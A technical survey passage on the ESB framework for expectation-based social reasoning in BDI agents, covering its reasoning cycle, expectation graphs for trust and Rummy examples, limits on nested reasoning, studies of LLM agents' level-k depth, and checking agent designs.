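Each ESB cycle has two phases. In the first, the agent updates its expectations in the light of what it has observed. In the second, it checks the behaviour rules and changes the planner's beliefs accordingly. The engine that runs this cycle beside Jason is called ESB-RS. The version of *Executing Specifications of Social Reasoning Agents* that Omicini, Sardina and Vasconcelos (2011) published in *Declarative Agent Languages and Technologies VIII* breaks the cycle into smaller steps. For agent A they would go as follows:

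1. A checks the conditions of its active expectations to find out which are current.
2. A adds the expected beliefs of the current ones to the BDI store, for example "trust in B is −".
3. A applies its reasoning strategy to select the futures that it will consider.
4. A checks each behaviour rule and makes the belief changes that follow, for example by adding "withhold drawings from B".
5. The BDI planner chooses a plan and acts as usual.
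6. A checks the tests and applies the responses, which gives the active set for the next cycle.

The planner acts before A checks the tests because its action may gather evidence. For example, A might ask B whether the gears have left the warehouse, and the answer could determine the result of a test.

The planner uses beliefs from the behaviour rules as guards, the BDI programmers' term for conditions on plans. The paper in Omicini and colleagues' volume gives an example from robot football. Andy has the ball and wants Barney to run up one side of the pitch, receive a pass and shoot, while Cathy runs up the other side as a feint. Andy's plan for passing has three guards: he has the ball, he has a joint intention with Barney for the pass, and he has one with Cathy for the feint. Another of Andy's plans sends the requests to Barney and Cathy. Its guard is a belief that a behaviour rule adds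 when a player is free and a joint intention with that player is possible. The planner does not need the reasoning behind these beliefs, and it chooses between plans as it would with any other guards.

A guard can also limit which plans the agent can choose. In the joint-intentions case, once an agent learns that the shared goal has been reached or become pointless, a behaviour rule adds a belief that the agent must notify its partner. The designer can write the guards so that this belief blocks every plan except sending the notification.

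Wallace and Rovatsos want every influence on the planner's other beliefs to pass through an explicit behaviour rule. The designer can then replace the five trust levels with another scheme without changing the plans, as long as the new rules still produce beliefs such as "withhold drawings from B".

However, the software doesn't enforce this. In the second step of the cycle, A puts the expected beliefs into the BDI store, so a programmer could write a purchasing plan with "trust in B is −−" as a guard and bypass the behaviour rules. In the 2015 paper's formal definition, only behaviour rules change the planner's store, but the program it describes still adds expected beliefs to the belief base. The team would need a convention against plans whose guards mention social beliefs, or an automatic check that rejects them.

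### What the 2015 version fixed and what it left

The 2015 paper makes the rules easier to write. The underlying language is propositional, meaning its basic statements have no internal structure, so a designer would in principle need a separate rule for each supplier. ESB-RS allows variables as a shorthand. An expectation such as "if I trust X, I expect to trade with X" expands into one instance for each agent that A trusts. The 2015 version also lets a behaviour rule combine a condition on the future with an ordinary condition on Jason's present beliefs. The program can check the present condition first, which takes less computation, and skip the projection if that condition fails.

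The 2015 version is less clear than its predecessor about when a test has failed. The earlier paper gave each expectation one test that confirms it and another that rejects it. For a delivery, the arrival of the gears could confirm the expectation and the passing of the deadline could reject it. The 2015 version has a single test and gives two accounts of failure. According to the logical definition above, the test has failed when A believes that it failed. But in the summary of the reasoning cycle, it has failed whenever A doesn't believe that it succeeded. Under the second account, A could place its first order with B on Monday, find no gears on Tuesday and cut its trust from 0 to −−, even though B had promised them for Thursday. A programmer should follow the first account or go back to separate tests.

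The example also shows that ESB has no clock, so something outside the expectations has to detect that Thursday has passed and tell A that the delivery failed. Wallace and Rovatsos recognise a related problem. A program that followed their formal cycle exactly could update its expectations repeatedly before the planner received any new information. They recommend making one update at a time, then waiting for new test results.

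*Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (2021) uses a logic by Stephen Cranefield in which an expectation rule pairs a condition on the past and present with a formula about the future. The formula can include "next", "eventually" and "always", and the program checks whether later events fulfil or violate it. ESB can instead specify which expectations should replace a fulfilled or disappointed one, but it treats each expectation as an atom, so it cannot reason about its contents.

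The norms case study required a comparison that ESB cannot make across expectations. Suppose a robot may not put any block on block c, but has permission to put block a there. To recognise the permission as an exception to the ban, a program has to compare what the two norms are about. Wallace and Rovatsos therefore put this piece of social reasoning on the planner's side, in Jason code that gives priority to the more specific norm, or to the more recent one if both have the same scope.

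Counting is similarly awkward because the set of expectations is finite. To count, A needs a separate expectation for each value, up to some maximum. The five trust levels are in effect a counter with a minimum and a maximum. A could keep an unlimited tally of B's deliveries as an ordinary Jason belief and use it in a condition, but the projection could not predict how the tally would change.

ESB also does not guarantee that the rules are consistent. Suppose one behaviour rule removes "B is a possible supplier" because A's trust in B can never recover, while another adds it because nobody else has gears in stock. If both conditions hold, the definition requires A to believe and not to believe the same thing. Wallace and Rovatsos leave such conflicts to the implementation because, they argue, every method of belief revision faces them. Responses can also conflict, and ESB applies them in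 an order that does not depend on the strength of the evidence. The earlier version uses the order that the designer specified. The 2015 definition applies the responses to successful tests before those to failed ones, so if a successful test removes an expectation and a failed test adds it, the expectation stays active.

Finally, the designer has to supply all the expectations in advance. ESB-RS can switch them on and off while the agent runs, but adding a new one would require an extension that rebuilds the model and checks it for problems caused by the addition. Later work on expectations has a similar limitation. A contribution to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the Expectation Event Calculus, a logic that lets an agent reason about what it would expect if events went differently. Recent work with that logic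 relied on passive observation and on signals that programmers had taught the agents to interpret. The contribution calls for agents that build explicit logical models of others by interacting with them.

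## Limiting how far an agent reasons about others

Purchasing agent A has to search its expectation graph to apply a rule such as "discard B if trust in B can never recover". Each node is a set of expectations that A might hold, and each edge is a test outcome that moves A from one set to another. The graph can become very large, so designers use reasoning strategies to prune it. When B is also reasoning about A, a limit on how many levels of "I think that you think" A should work through also matters.

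### From a list of expectations to a graph

Each expectation is either active or inactive, so $n$ expectations give $2^n$ possible sets. The trust mechanism for one supplier and one witness needs nine expectations, which makes 512 sets. A second supplier with nine expectations of its own raises the number to 262,144.

To find the edges, a program takes a set $E$, supposes that one of its tests succeeds or fails, and applies the response:

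$$E' = (E \cup \text{added}) \setminus \text{removed}.$$

Most of the possible sets never arise. A cannot trust B at level + and level − at once, because every response that adds one trust level removes another. If each complaint expectation is active only alongside the trust level it applies to, A can reach just five of the 512 sets.

### Five expectations about a Rummy opponent

Wallace and Rovatsos first used a card game to illustrate this in 2009. In Rummy, players collect either cards of the same rank or runs of consecutive cards in one suit. Player A sees opponent B pick up the 2♦ and assumes that B wants it for one of these purposes, but not both. A has five expectations:

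| | Expected belief | Test | If the test succeeds | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B is collecting 2s | B, having discarded no 2s, picks up another | add 3, 4; remove 2, 5 | remove 1 |
| 2 | B is collecting a diamond run | B, having discarded no card that fits a run with the 2♦, picks one up | add 5; remove 1, 3, 4 | add 3, 4; remove 2, 5 |
| 3 | B is not collecting 2s | B ignores a 2 | no change | add 2, 5; remove 1, 3 |
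| 4 | B does not want 2s for either purpose | B ignores a 2 | no change | add 2, 5; remove 1, 3 |
| 5 | B is collecting a diamond run | B, having discarded no card that fits a run with the 3♦, picks up another | add 2; remove 1, 3, 4 | add 1, 3, 4; remove 2, 5 |

The table leaves out the conditions under which expectations produce beliefs. Expectation 3, for instance, produces a belief only after B has discarded the 2♣. A response can therefore add "B is not collecting 2s" just after B has picked up a second 2. This makes the new expectation active, but A won't adopt the belief unless B discards the 2♣.

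Five expectations give 32 possible sets, and A starts with {1, 2, 5}. Taking one test outcome at a time, the search for reachable sets goes like this:

1. **From {1, 2, 5}:** if test 1 succeeds, the response removes 2 and 5 and adds 3 and 4, which leaves {1, 3, 4}. If test 1 fails, the response removes 1 and leaves {2, 5}. Tests 2 and 5 lead to {2, 5} if they succeed and to {1, 3, 4} if they fail.
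2. **From {2, 5}:** a failure of test 2 leads to {3, 4}, and a failure of test 5 leads to {1, 3, 4}. Successes change nothing.
3. **From {1, 3, 4}:** a failure of test 1 leads to {3, 4}, and a failure of test 3 or 4 leads to {2, 4, 5}. Successes change nothing.
4. **From {3, 4}:** a failure of either test leads to {2, 4, 5}. Successes change nothing.
5. **From {2, 4, 5}:** a success of test 2 or 5 leads to {2, 5}. A failure of test 2 leads to {3, 4}, and a failure of test 5 leads to {1, 3, 4}. Test 4 changes nothing either way.

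The last step produces no new set, so A can reach only five sets and can ignore the other 27. It never returns to the starting set, but it can move between any two of the other four. Later play can therefore bring back any belief in the table, so A should never rule one out for good.

The count of five sets depends on taking one outcome at a time, but ESB's formal definition also includes edges for several outcomes at once. For example, if A holds {2, 4, 5} and B picks up the 2♠, tests 2, 4 and 5 all fail. Applying the three responses together leaves {4}, which is not among the five sets. A designer relying on the graph therefore needs to know how the program handles an event that settles several tests.

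### Building the graph once

ESB-RS builds the graph as a finite-state machine instead of listing all the subsets. For each expectation, it records whether the condition holds, whether the agent adopts the expected belief, and the test's result. It then checks the expectations in pairs to find which responses switch which expectations on or off. Thirty expectations have more than a billion subsets but only 900 such pairs, counting each expectation's effect on itself. A model checker, a program that tests whether a state machine satisfies a logical formula, then uses this description to generate only the sets that the agent can reach from its starting point.

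This happens once, when the agent starts. Afterwards the agent keeps track of where it is in the graph. In each cycle it still cuts the graph down according to its reasoning strategy and checks the behaviour rules against what remains, so compilation moves only part of the work out of the running agent. With five reachable sets, a program could also check every rule about the future in every set beforehand and store the answers in a table. ESB-RS does not do this, and it would be impractical for a large graph.

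Wallace and Rovatsos acknowledge that listing every subset of expectations makes the specification grow exponentially. Their pairwise method avoids this, but the number of reachable sets may still be large. Suppose an agent starts with $n$ active expectations, and each disappears when its own test fails. Any combination of tests may fail, so the agent can reach all $2^n$ sets, and limiting the search to reachable sets does not make it smaller.

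The number of reachable sets also grows quickly in the trust example. One supplier has five, but ten suppliers whose trust levels change independently have $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, combinations. The designer could instead give each supplier a separate graph, for a total of 50 sets. Separate graphs would be enough for the rule about trust that can never recover, but not for a rule that compares two suppliers' futures.

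### What a reasoning strategy can get wrong

Limiting the graph to reachable sets adds no errors, because the agent could never have entered the others. Reasoning strategies also ignore sets or transitions that the agent could reach. They are better justified by the size of the graph than by Wallace and Rovatsos's worry that the search may never end without them. That worry applies only to a program that follows every path separately. The expectation graph is finite, so a program that marks the sets it has visited will always finish, as the Rummy search did. Size was also the reason m2InFFrA kept only one frame active at a time, with a similar loss.

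Formally, a reasoning strategy is a subset of the paths through the graph, and the agent evaluates its behaviour rules only on those paths. "Trust never recovers" is true if no path leads to recovery, so removing paths can make the agent judge it true when it is false, but not false when it is true. "A joint intention is possible" needs only one suitable path, so removing paths can make the agent judge it false when it is true. The agent misses an opportunity if it makes the second mistake, but the first can lead it to discard a good supplier permanently. It should therefore be most cautious about removing paths when it applies the discard rule.

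A depth limit restricts reasoning to the next few steps, such as ten interactions or twenty witness reports in the trust example. If each interaction can go well or badly, a program that follows each path separately must check 1,024 paths for ten interactions and over a million for twenty. But with a limit of ten interactions, "never again" means only "not within the next ten interactions". If A's rules restore trust only after twelve good deliveries in a row, A will find no recovery and discard B.

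The same error occurs in the Rummy graph. Wallace and Rovatsos propose looking one step ahead near the end of the game, when longer predictions mean little. Suppose A holds expectations 3 and 4. One step can only lead to {2, 4, 5} or leave A at {3, 4}. Neither set contains expectation 1, that B is collecting 2s, so A concludes that it will never hold that expectation again. But a second step can lead to {1, 3, 4}, which does contain it. If A has a rule to discard its own 2s once B can no longer want them, it might discard them too early. On the last turn, though, looking one step ahead is enough.

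Another reasoning strategy considers only bad outcomes. In the trust example, A ignores good interactions and good reports when it predicts trust. This removes at least half the branches if every test has one good and one bad outcome. However, trust cannot rise without good outcomes, so the discard condition "trust is −− and can never recover" is true of every supplier at −−. A would therefore discard even a supplier that could restore its reputation through an audit. The same strategy makes A more cautious under the rule that discards B if A will always trust another supplier more. A considers the possibility that the preferred supplier will deliver late and fall below B, so it keeps B.

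This strategy is also easy to implement wrongly. ESB-RS lets a designer exclude all successful tests or all failed ones, but a successful test can mean that something went wrong. For example, A's complaint expectation succeeds when C reports a missed delivery, so excluding successful tests would hide complaints as well as good deliveries. The designer therefore has to name the particular expectations to exclude.

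A designer can also tell A to predict only high-value interactions, which saves work if A places many small orders and few large ones. But if A would offer a distrusted supplier only small trial orders, the supplier can regain trust only through them, and this strategy leaves those orders out. It can also make trust look secure when a series of late screw deliveries would destroy it. ESB cannot inspect the contents of an expectation, so the designer would probably need separate expectations for large and small orders, which would enlarge the full graph that the strategy is meant to reduce.

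Wallace and Rovatsos also sketch a strategy for Rummy based on minimax, the principle of choosing the move with the best result if the opponent always replies in the most damaging way. B scores +1 for discarding a card, 0 for ignoring one and −1 for picking one up, because a pickup gives B something useful. A builds a tree of possible moves to a fixed depth, adds up the scores along each path and keeps only the lowest-scoring paths. With two moves and three options for each, there are nine sequences, and A checks its rules only against the one with two pickups, which has the lowest score, −2.

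The saving is smaller than it seems, because a simple version has to build all nine sequences to find the lowest. A would also conclude that B will never discard anything, although B may do so on the next turn. A rule that applies when B might give up on a run would then never take effect. The score of 0 for ignoring a card is also questionable. It assumes that this reveals nothing, but expectations 3 and 4 treat an ignored 2 as evidence about B's hand. The graph also leaves out A's own moves, so it covers only the opponent's half of minimax.

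These proposals go beyond what the software can do. ESB-RS can forbid particular states and test outcomes in the next step, but it would need a step counter to impose a general depth limit and a way to score expectations to use minimax. It also cannot change reasoning strategy during a game, so it could not switch to looking only one step ahead near the end.

### Limiting nested reasoning

A reasoning strategy limits how far ahead A predicts its own beliefs, but not the nesting depth, which is the number of levels of "I think that you think" in A's model of others. ESB treats "C thinks that A distrusts B" as a single statement with no internal structure, so a designer who wants A to follow C's reasoning has to write out each step. Other models, such as the decision-theoretic family called interactive POMDPs, build in nesting by letting an agent's beliefs include models of other agents that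 themselves contain beliefs.

Behavioural economists study nesting depth with level-k models. A level-0 player does not reason about the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. The standard test is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If level-0 players choose at random, they average 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. In general,

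$$s_k = \gamma s_{k-1} = \gamma^k s_0,$$

where $s_k$ is the level-$k$ guess and $\gamma$ is two thirds. Only endless nesting leads to 0, which is the game's equilibrium, the one guess from which nobody gains by deviating if everyone makes it.

It may seem odd that a level-3 player believes everyone else is at level 2. In a cognitive hierarchy model, players instead expect a mixture of all the lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) puts both models into one formula:

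$$s_k = \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} p^{\,k-h} f(h)\, s_h}{\sum_{h=0}^{k-1} p^{\,k-h} f(h)}.$$

Here $f(h)$ is the share of players at level $h$, and $p$ controls how much weight a player gives to levels further below its own. As $p$ approaches 0, the player considers only the level just below, as in a level-k model. At $p=1$ the player knows the true proportions of the lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy. The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player, so a level-2 player with $p=1$ expects an average of 40.

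| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that first-round guesses in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment clustered near 37. If that was also the average, the winning number, two-thirds of the average, was about 24.7. Of the level-k guesses, level 2 is closest to this number, while level 3 is off by almost 10 and the equilibrium guess of 0 by almost 25. Limiting nested reasoning can therefore improve predictions as well as save time, because a player who overestimates how far others reason will misjudge what they do.

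How deeply people reason about others depends on the task. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reports that people seem to reach level 3 or 4 in a numerical version of rock-paper-scissors, but sometimes struggle with second-order reasoning when the payoffs are more complex, though step-by-step training helps. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) notes from earlier research that deeper nesting is especially useful in negotiations with incomplete information and in games with limited bidding. This makes sense for negotiations, where an offer also tells the other side something about the person making it.

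In Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta's model, a player chooses how deeply to reason by weighing the value of another step against the effort it takes. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites this model alongside two experimental studies in which higher-level players thought for longer. Those results fit the idea that deeper reasoning takes more effort, but they do not show that players choose their depth by weighing that effort against the value.

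The agents that A reasons about have limits too. *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources* (2009) gives a logic for agents with limited resources that reason about one another's beliefs, and identifies incorrect belief ascription as a problem. For example, A might assume that B has drawn an obvious conclusion when B has not had time to do so. To address this, the paper proposes including in the logic how the agents reason.

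### Matching the partner's depth

If the best depth depends on the partner, an agent needs an estimate of how deeply the partner reasons, which it can either infer from past play or be given. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) models rock-paper-scissors with an adaptive player that keeps a probability for each level the opponent might be using, updates the probabilities after each round, and responds to the resulting prediction. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) sets out tests of both approaches for language models. In one condition the model receives a description of how deeply its opponent reasons, and in the other it can request 30 of the opponent's past actions.

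The evidence on whether language models adapt by themselves is mixed. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family from 2024, and concluded that each model settles on a fixed level of reasoning and does not revise it as a game unfolds. In a ten-round game where players contribute to a shared pot, human contributions fell over time, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and the models did not withhold them in the last round. Contributing nothing is the most profitable choice for a selfish player whatever the others do, so the flat contributions suggest that the models failed to adapt but do not show how deeply they reasoned. Teo's draft cites a benchmark by Affonso in which other models did stop cooperating in the last round, so the result may not extend beyond this older family.

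*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when two agents' depths of reasoning about each other don't match. All the agents ran on the language model LLaMA 3.3 70B. A depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings, a depth-1 agent assumes its partner is at depth 0, and a depth-2 agent assumes its partner is at depth 1. In the simplest task, two agents each choose one of two options for 15 rounds. They earn 5 points each when they choose differently and nothing when they choose the same. They can't communicate, but each remembers the other's last choice.

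Suppose both agents have just chosen left. A depth-0 agent responds to its partner's "left" by switching to right. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays on left. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two depth-1 agents both stay, two depth-0 agents both switch, and neither pair ever scores. A depth-0 agent and a depth-1 agent separate at once and continue to score.

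| Depths of the pair | Points in the choice game (maximum 75) | Steps in a navigation task (limit 30) | Steps in Overcooked (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2–30.0 | 95.0–99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 43.8–44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 48.9–51.0 |

The figures are averages of 30 runs, and fewer steps are better. Ranges show the results when the two agents swapped roles. In the navigation task, the agents have to reach their own targets without blocking each other. In Overcooked, they cook and deliver soup together in a small simulated kitchen.

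Mu and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate best when their depths differ by one. In the choice game, however, a pair coordinates whenever one agent switches and the other stays, which may not require adjacent depths. Depths 0 and 2 produce the same action there, and by the same reasoning a depth-3 agent would act like a depth-1 agent and coordinate perfectly with a depth-0 agent. Mu and colleagues tested no depth above 2, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

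The adaptive agent simulates a partner at each of the three depths and compares the predictions with what the real partner does. It chooses among the predictions in one of two ways. Follow-the-Leader uses the prediction of whichever simulated partner has made the fewest mistakes. Hedge gives each simulated partner a weight, multiplies that weight by about 0.37 after every mistake, and picks a prediction at random in proportion to the weights. The agent then takes the action that fits the chosen prediction.

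Follow-the-Leader scored the full 75 points with partners at depths 0 and 2, and 70 with a partner at depth 1, which means it lost one round. Hedge scored between 70 and about 73. But two Follow-the-Leader agents playing each other scored 0. They start with the same records and see the same failures, so they presumably revise their estimates in the same way and keep colliding. Two Hedge agents averaged 68, since random choice can break the tie. So a designer who plans to run many copies of one adaptive agent should test the copies together.

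It matters more that the adaptive agent predicts the other agent's choice correctly than that it identifies the correct depth. It cannot distinguish depth 0 from depth 2 in the choice game, but this does no harm because the right response to both is the same. It could matter if the agent used its depth estimate in another task. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* describes a similar difficulty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where analysis of single rounds cannot distinguish the levels because every player above level 0 defects. Information about players' beliefs as well as their choices helps to distinguish the levels.

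Matching also mattered less in a version of the choice game with more ways to succeed. Mu and colleagues added a third option, so that two of the three options worked against any choice by the partner, and made the language model's output more random. When agents remembered only the last choice, mismatched pairs scored between 40.5 and 66 points and matched pairs between 46.5 and 74. Because both changes were made at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

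In Overcooked, Mu and colleagues also included two partners that do not use language models, a simple planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Across the mixed pairings, the better adaptive agent took 48.1 steps on average, compared with 56.0 for the best language-model agent of fixed depth. The trained agent took 49.1, so adaptation clearly improved on a fixed depth but barely on ordinary training for the task. This form of adaptation also doesn't save computation, because the agent simulates all three depths on every move. It could drop a simulated partner after several wrong predictions, but would then notice more slowly if the real partner changed.

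## Checking and comparing agent designs

When a designer writes an agent's social rules separately from its action planning, a program can work out many of the rules' consequences before the agent interacts with other agents. Wallace and Rovatsos list automated analysis of designs among their aims for ESB. They also want a common format to make different methods easier to compare.

### What the rules reveal before the agent runs

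A designer can search the expectation graph for missing sets. In the Rummy example, only the starting set contains both of player A's theories about B (that B is collecting 2s and that B is collecting a diamond run), and A can never return to it. A designer who wanted A to consider both theories again after confusing evidence would have to add a response for that.

A designer can also check for conflicting beliefs, and the published Rummy rules allow one. Suppose B picks up the 2♦, later discards the 2♣, and then discards the 4♦. The 2♣ makes test 1 fail, which leaves {2, 5}. The 4♦ would fit a run with the 2♦ or the 3♦, so tests 2 and 5 fail, and their responses produce {1, 3, 4}. Expectation 1 applies because B picked up the 2♦, and expectation 3 applies because B discarded the 2♣. A now believes both that B is collecting 2s and that B isn't.

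The model checker wouldn't report this by default, because in ESB the two beliefs are just different labels. The designer has to use it to check whether expectations 1 and 3 can apply at the same time.

Behaviour rules can go wrong in similar ways. A rule that never fires is either redundant or mistaken. For example, the rule for discarding supplier B would mistakenly never fire if the lowest trust level kept a response that raised trust. If a rule always fires, its condition is unnecessary and the designer might as well build the result into the planner. If one rule adds a belief that another removes, the designer can check whether both could ever fire together.

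These checks compare the rules only with one another, so they cannot show whether on-time delivery is a good test of trustworthiness.

### Rewriting conditions for each set

In 2009 Wallace and Rovatsos described an algorithm that does much of this work for behaviour rules. For each reachable set, it rewrites every rule's condition. If the condition is bound to be true under that set, the algorithm replaces it with "true". If the condition is bound to be false, the agent can ignore the rule while it holds that set. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for the smallest combination of facts that would make the condition true, and the running agent checks only those facts. The set already determines which futures are possible, so the agent only has to determine which of the set's expectations currently apply.

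Here are three invented rules for the Rummy player:

- **Rule P:** discard a 2 if A can never again expect B to be collecting 2s.
- **Rule Q:** keep diamonds if A may at some point expect B to be collecting a diamond run.
- **Rule R:** discard a 2 if A believes that B is not collecting 2s and does not want them for either purpose.

| Active set | Rule P | Rule Q | Rule R |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 5} | never | always | never |
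| {2, 5} | never | always | never |
| {1, 3, 4} | never | always | if 3 and 4 apply |
| {3, 4} | never | always | if 3 and 4 apply |
| {2, 4, 5} | never | always | never |

Rule P is useless because later play can always bring expectation 1 back. Rule Q amounts to "always keep diamonds". Rule R needs a check in two sets. In {1, 3, 4}, it makes no difference whether expectation 1 applies, so the algorithm leaves it out.

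Wallace and Rovatsos's Rummy rules cover three actions in five sets, or 15 combinations. The action's condition can never be true in 12 of these and is always true in one, so the agent only needs to check the other two during play. Those two fall in at most two sets, so the agent has nothing to check in at least three of the five. A rule that can never fire in one set may still fire in another, so it may still be needed.

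Rewriting the rules also makes it clear that, together, they never permit A to discard the 2♦. In a game with one pack, B has already taken the 2♦, so the ban usually makes no difference to A. But if B discards the card and A picks it up, A must keep it for the rest of the game. This looks more like an oversight than something the designer intended, though the algorithm can't determine which it is.

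A smallest combination is enough only if further beliefs can't make the condition false again. Suppose a rule says to discard a 2 if A believes that B is not collecting 2s and does not believe that B is collecting them. In {1, 3, 4} this condition is true when expectation 3 applies alone, but false when expectation 1 applies too, so the rewritten condition would have to mention both. A designer should also run the analysis on the full graph, even if the agent will use a reasoning strategy to prune it during play, because there is usually more time before the agent starts and pruning can lead to a wrong result of "never".

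### Does the check describe the agent that runs?

A result about the graph is useful only if the agent behaves as the graph predicts. In 2009, Wallace and Rovatsos left a gap between their graph algorithms and their logical definition of ESB. Their 2015 paper revises the definition but does not prove that it agrees with the algorithms. In that paper, they write that their procedure "in principle" produces a state machine with the same structure as the expectation graph.

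The gap can change what an agent does. The 2015 definition evaluates a behaviour rule from the expectations that currently apply, whereas the state machine tracks all the active ones. Suppose B picks up the 2♦ and the 2♥, then discards the 2♠. A's active set is now {3, 4}. Neither expectation applies, because B has not discarded the 2♣ or ignored a 2, so the definition starts its projection from an empty set, which can never change. Rule P's condition is then true, and A discards its 2s. But starting from {3, 4}, A can reach {1, 3, 4} in two steps, so the condition is false. This is the sensible answer, but a designer who reasoned from the definition would conclude that the condition is true.

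The formula for expectations is also weaker than intended. Its weak "until" allows the state before the update to last forever, even after a test has succeeded. Under a strict reading, an agent could satisfy the formula while ignoring every response and keeping its original expected beliefs, so a check against this formula alone would pass agents that never learn anything about their partners.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) is relevant to checking the planner. It deals with a similar division, between logical decisions and continuous physical processes. Models that cover both at once scale poorly as the decisions become more complex, so the paper proposes model checking the decision-making component separately, then combining the result with an analysis of the continuous part.

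An agent can break a requirement even when each of its components passes its own check, so designers need to check the combination as carefully as the parts. Suppose purchasing agent A must not send confidential drawings to a supplier it distrusts. One check shows that A's social component adds the belief "withhold drawings from B" whenever its trust in supplier B is negative. Another shows that every plan for sending drawings has a guard that tests for that belief. But a BDI agent typically tests a guard when it adopts a plan, not before each step. A could adopt the plan on Monday, lose its trust in B on Tuesday and send the drawings on Wednesday. The designer has to make A test the guard again just before sending, or check the two components together.

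A program model checker avoids some of these problems by examining the agent's actual code. It explores the paths that the program could take, so the designer does not have to trust a separate model. But generating all those paths takes far longer than searching a small graph of social rules.

Cranefield and Winikoff address a different kind of checking, whether events have fulfilled or violated a social expectation. In their logic, each verdict depends only on what has happened so far. If B has promised delivery by Thursday, a monitor on Tuesday can't count the promise as broken, even if someone reading the records a week later knows that B missed the deadline. Such a monitor could supply the test results that ESB needs. It would not reveal a flaw in the design of A's response to a broken promise, but a designer can find that flaw without waiting for a promise to be broken.

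### Three methods in one format

The 2015 paper's case studies cover joint intentions, norms and opponent modelling. The trust mechanism is a fourth illustration, but Wallace and Rovatsos did not fully implement it.

**Joint intentions.** One agent requests a joint action, and the other agrees or refuses. The exchange is covered by four expectations. The first is that a request implies the sender is committed, the second is that an agreement implies the partner is committed, and the third is that the two commitments together make a joint intention. The fourth is that an agent must notify its partner. Only one of the four has a test that can succeed, and it checks whether the goal has been achieved, become irrelevant or failed. If the test succeeds, the response activates the duty to notify. Otherwise, the response removes that duty.

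Writing the rules out this way reveals a problem. In the published table, all four expectations are active at the start, including the duty to notify, whose only condition is that a joint intention exists. Suppose a robot agrees to help clear a room it has not yet seen. It doesn't know whether the room is already clear, so it can't conclude that the test has failed, and the duty to notify remains. The robot would believe that it must report a result before it has one. A looser reading, in which a test counts as failed whenever the agent doesn't believe it succeeded, would solve this problem, but it would also make purchasing agent A lose trust in B on Tuesday for a delivery due on Thursday. The designer could instead keep the stricter reading and leave the duty to notify out of the starting set.

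Wallace and Rovatsos translated NoA, Martin Kollingbaum's architecture for agents that choose which norms to follow. Most norms become a pair of expectations. The first represents the duty while it is in force, and the second restores it when a particular event occurs. For example, a robot's duty to keep a block clear lapses when the block is clear and returns when something lands on it. The second expectation also has a condition that lets the designer relax the duty.

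Relaxing the duty works if a programmer follows the prose description in the 2015 paper, but not if they follow its formal cycle. In the prose description, the agent responds only to tests of expectations that currently apply, so relaxing the duty stops it from returning. In the formal cycle, the agent responds to tests of all active expectations, so the duty returns anyway and the robot clears the block.

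This case study includes the paper's only comparison of behaviour. In a blocks world and in a more complex protocol for three-party letters of credit, the ESB version activated the same norms and chose the same plans as the original. This is good evidence that the translation preserved what mattered in those two scenarios. The translation also required more changes to the planner than Wallace and Rovatsos wanted.

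**Opponent modelling.** The Rummy example shows that ESB can represent beliefs that come and go as evidence changes, and its graph is the richest of the three examples. But Wallace and Rovatsos don't report results from any games. A simple ablation would have compared two players with the same planner, one with the expectations and one without, to see which won more often.

So the case studies measured almost nothing beyond expressiveness. They include no running times, error counts or records of how long the encodings took. They also leave out harder cases, such as a method that multiplies the probability of each opponent type after every move, which would need arithmetic that ESB lacks. Wallace and Rovatsos end their 2010 slides by asking how general the software is and which classes of social reasoning it can capture.

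The common format is also of limited help in comparing methods. The joint-intentions encoding has two reachable sets and the Rummy encoding has five, but this doesn't mean that Rummy involves more complex social reasoning. Wallace and Rovatsos point out that they could have written joint intentions with one expectation for each stage of the conversation, which would have produced a larger graph for the same protocol. Graph size mostly reflects the choices of whoever wrote the encoding, but a designer can fairly compare what two encodings let an agent do.

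### InFFrA and the AdHoc classifier

InFFrA's designers also applied their scheme to the opponent classifier AdHoc. In a large open system, an agent may meet each opponent only a few times, so AdHoc learns about types of opponent instead of modelling every individual separately.

The test setting was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player earns 3 points in each round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The table shows what an agent would earn over ten rounds against three simple types of opponent.

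| Opponent | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Copies the agent's last move, after cooperating first | 30 | 14 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |

The agent can lose 16 points by mistaking a copier for an unconditional cooperator. But the two behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so it has to defect at least once to tell them apart. A classifier therefore needs a way to choose informative moves as well as sort opponents.

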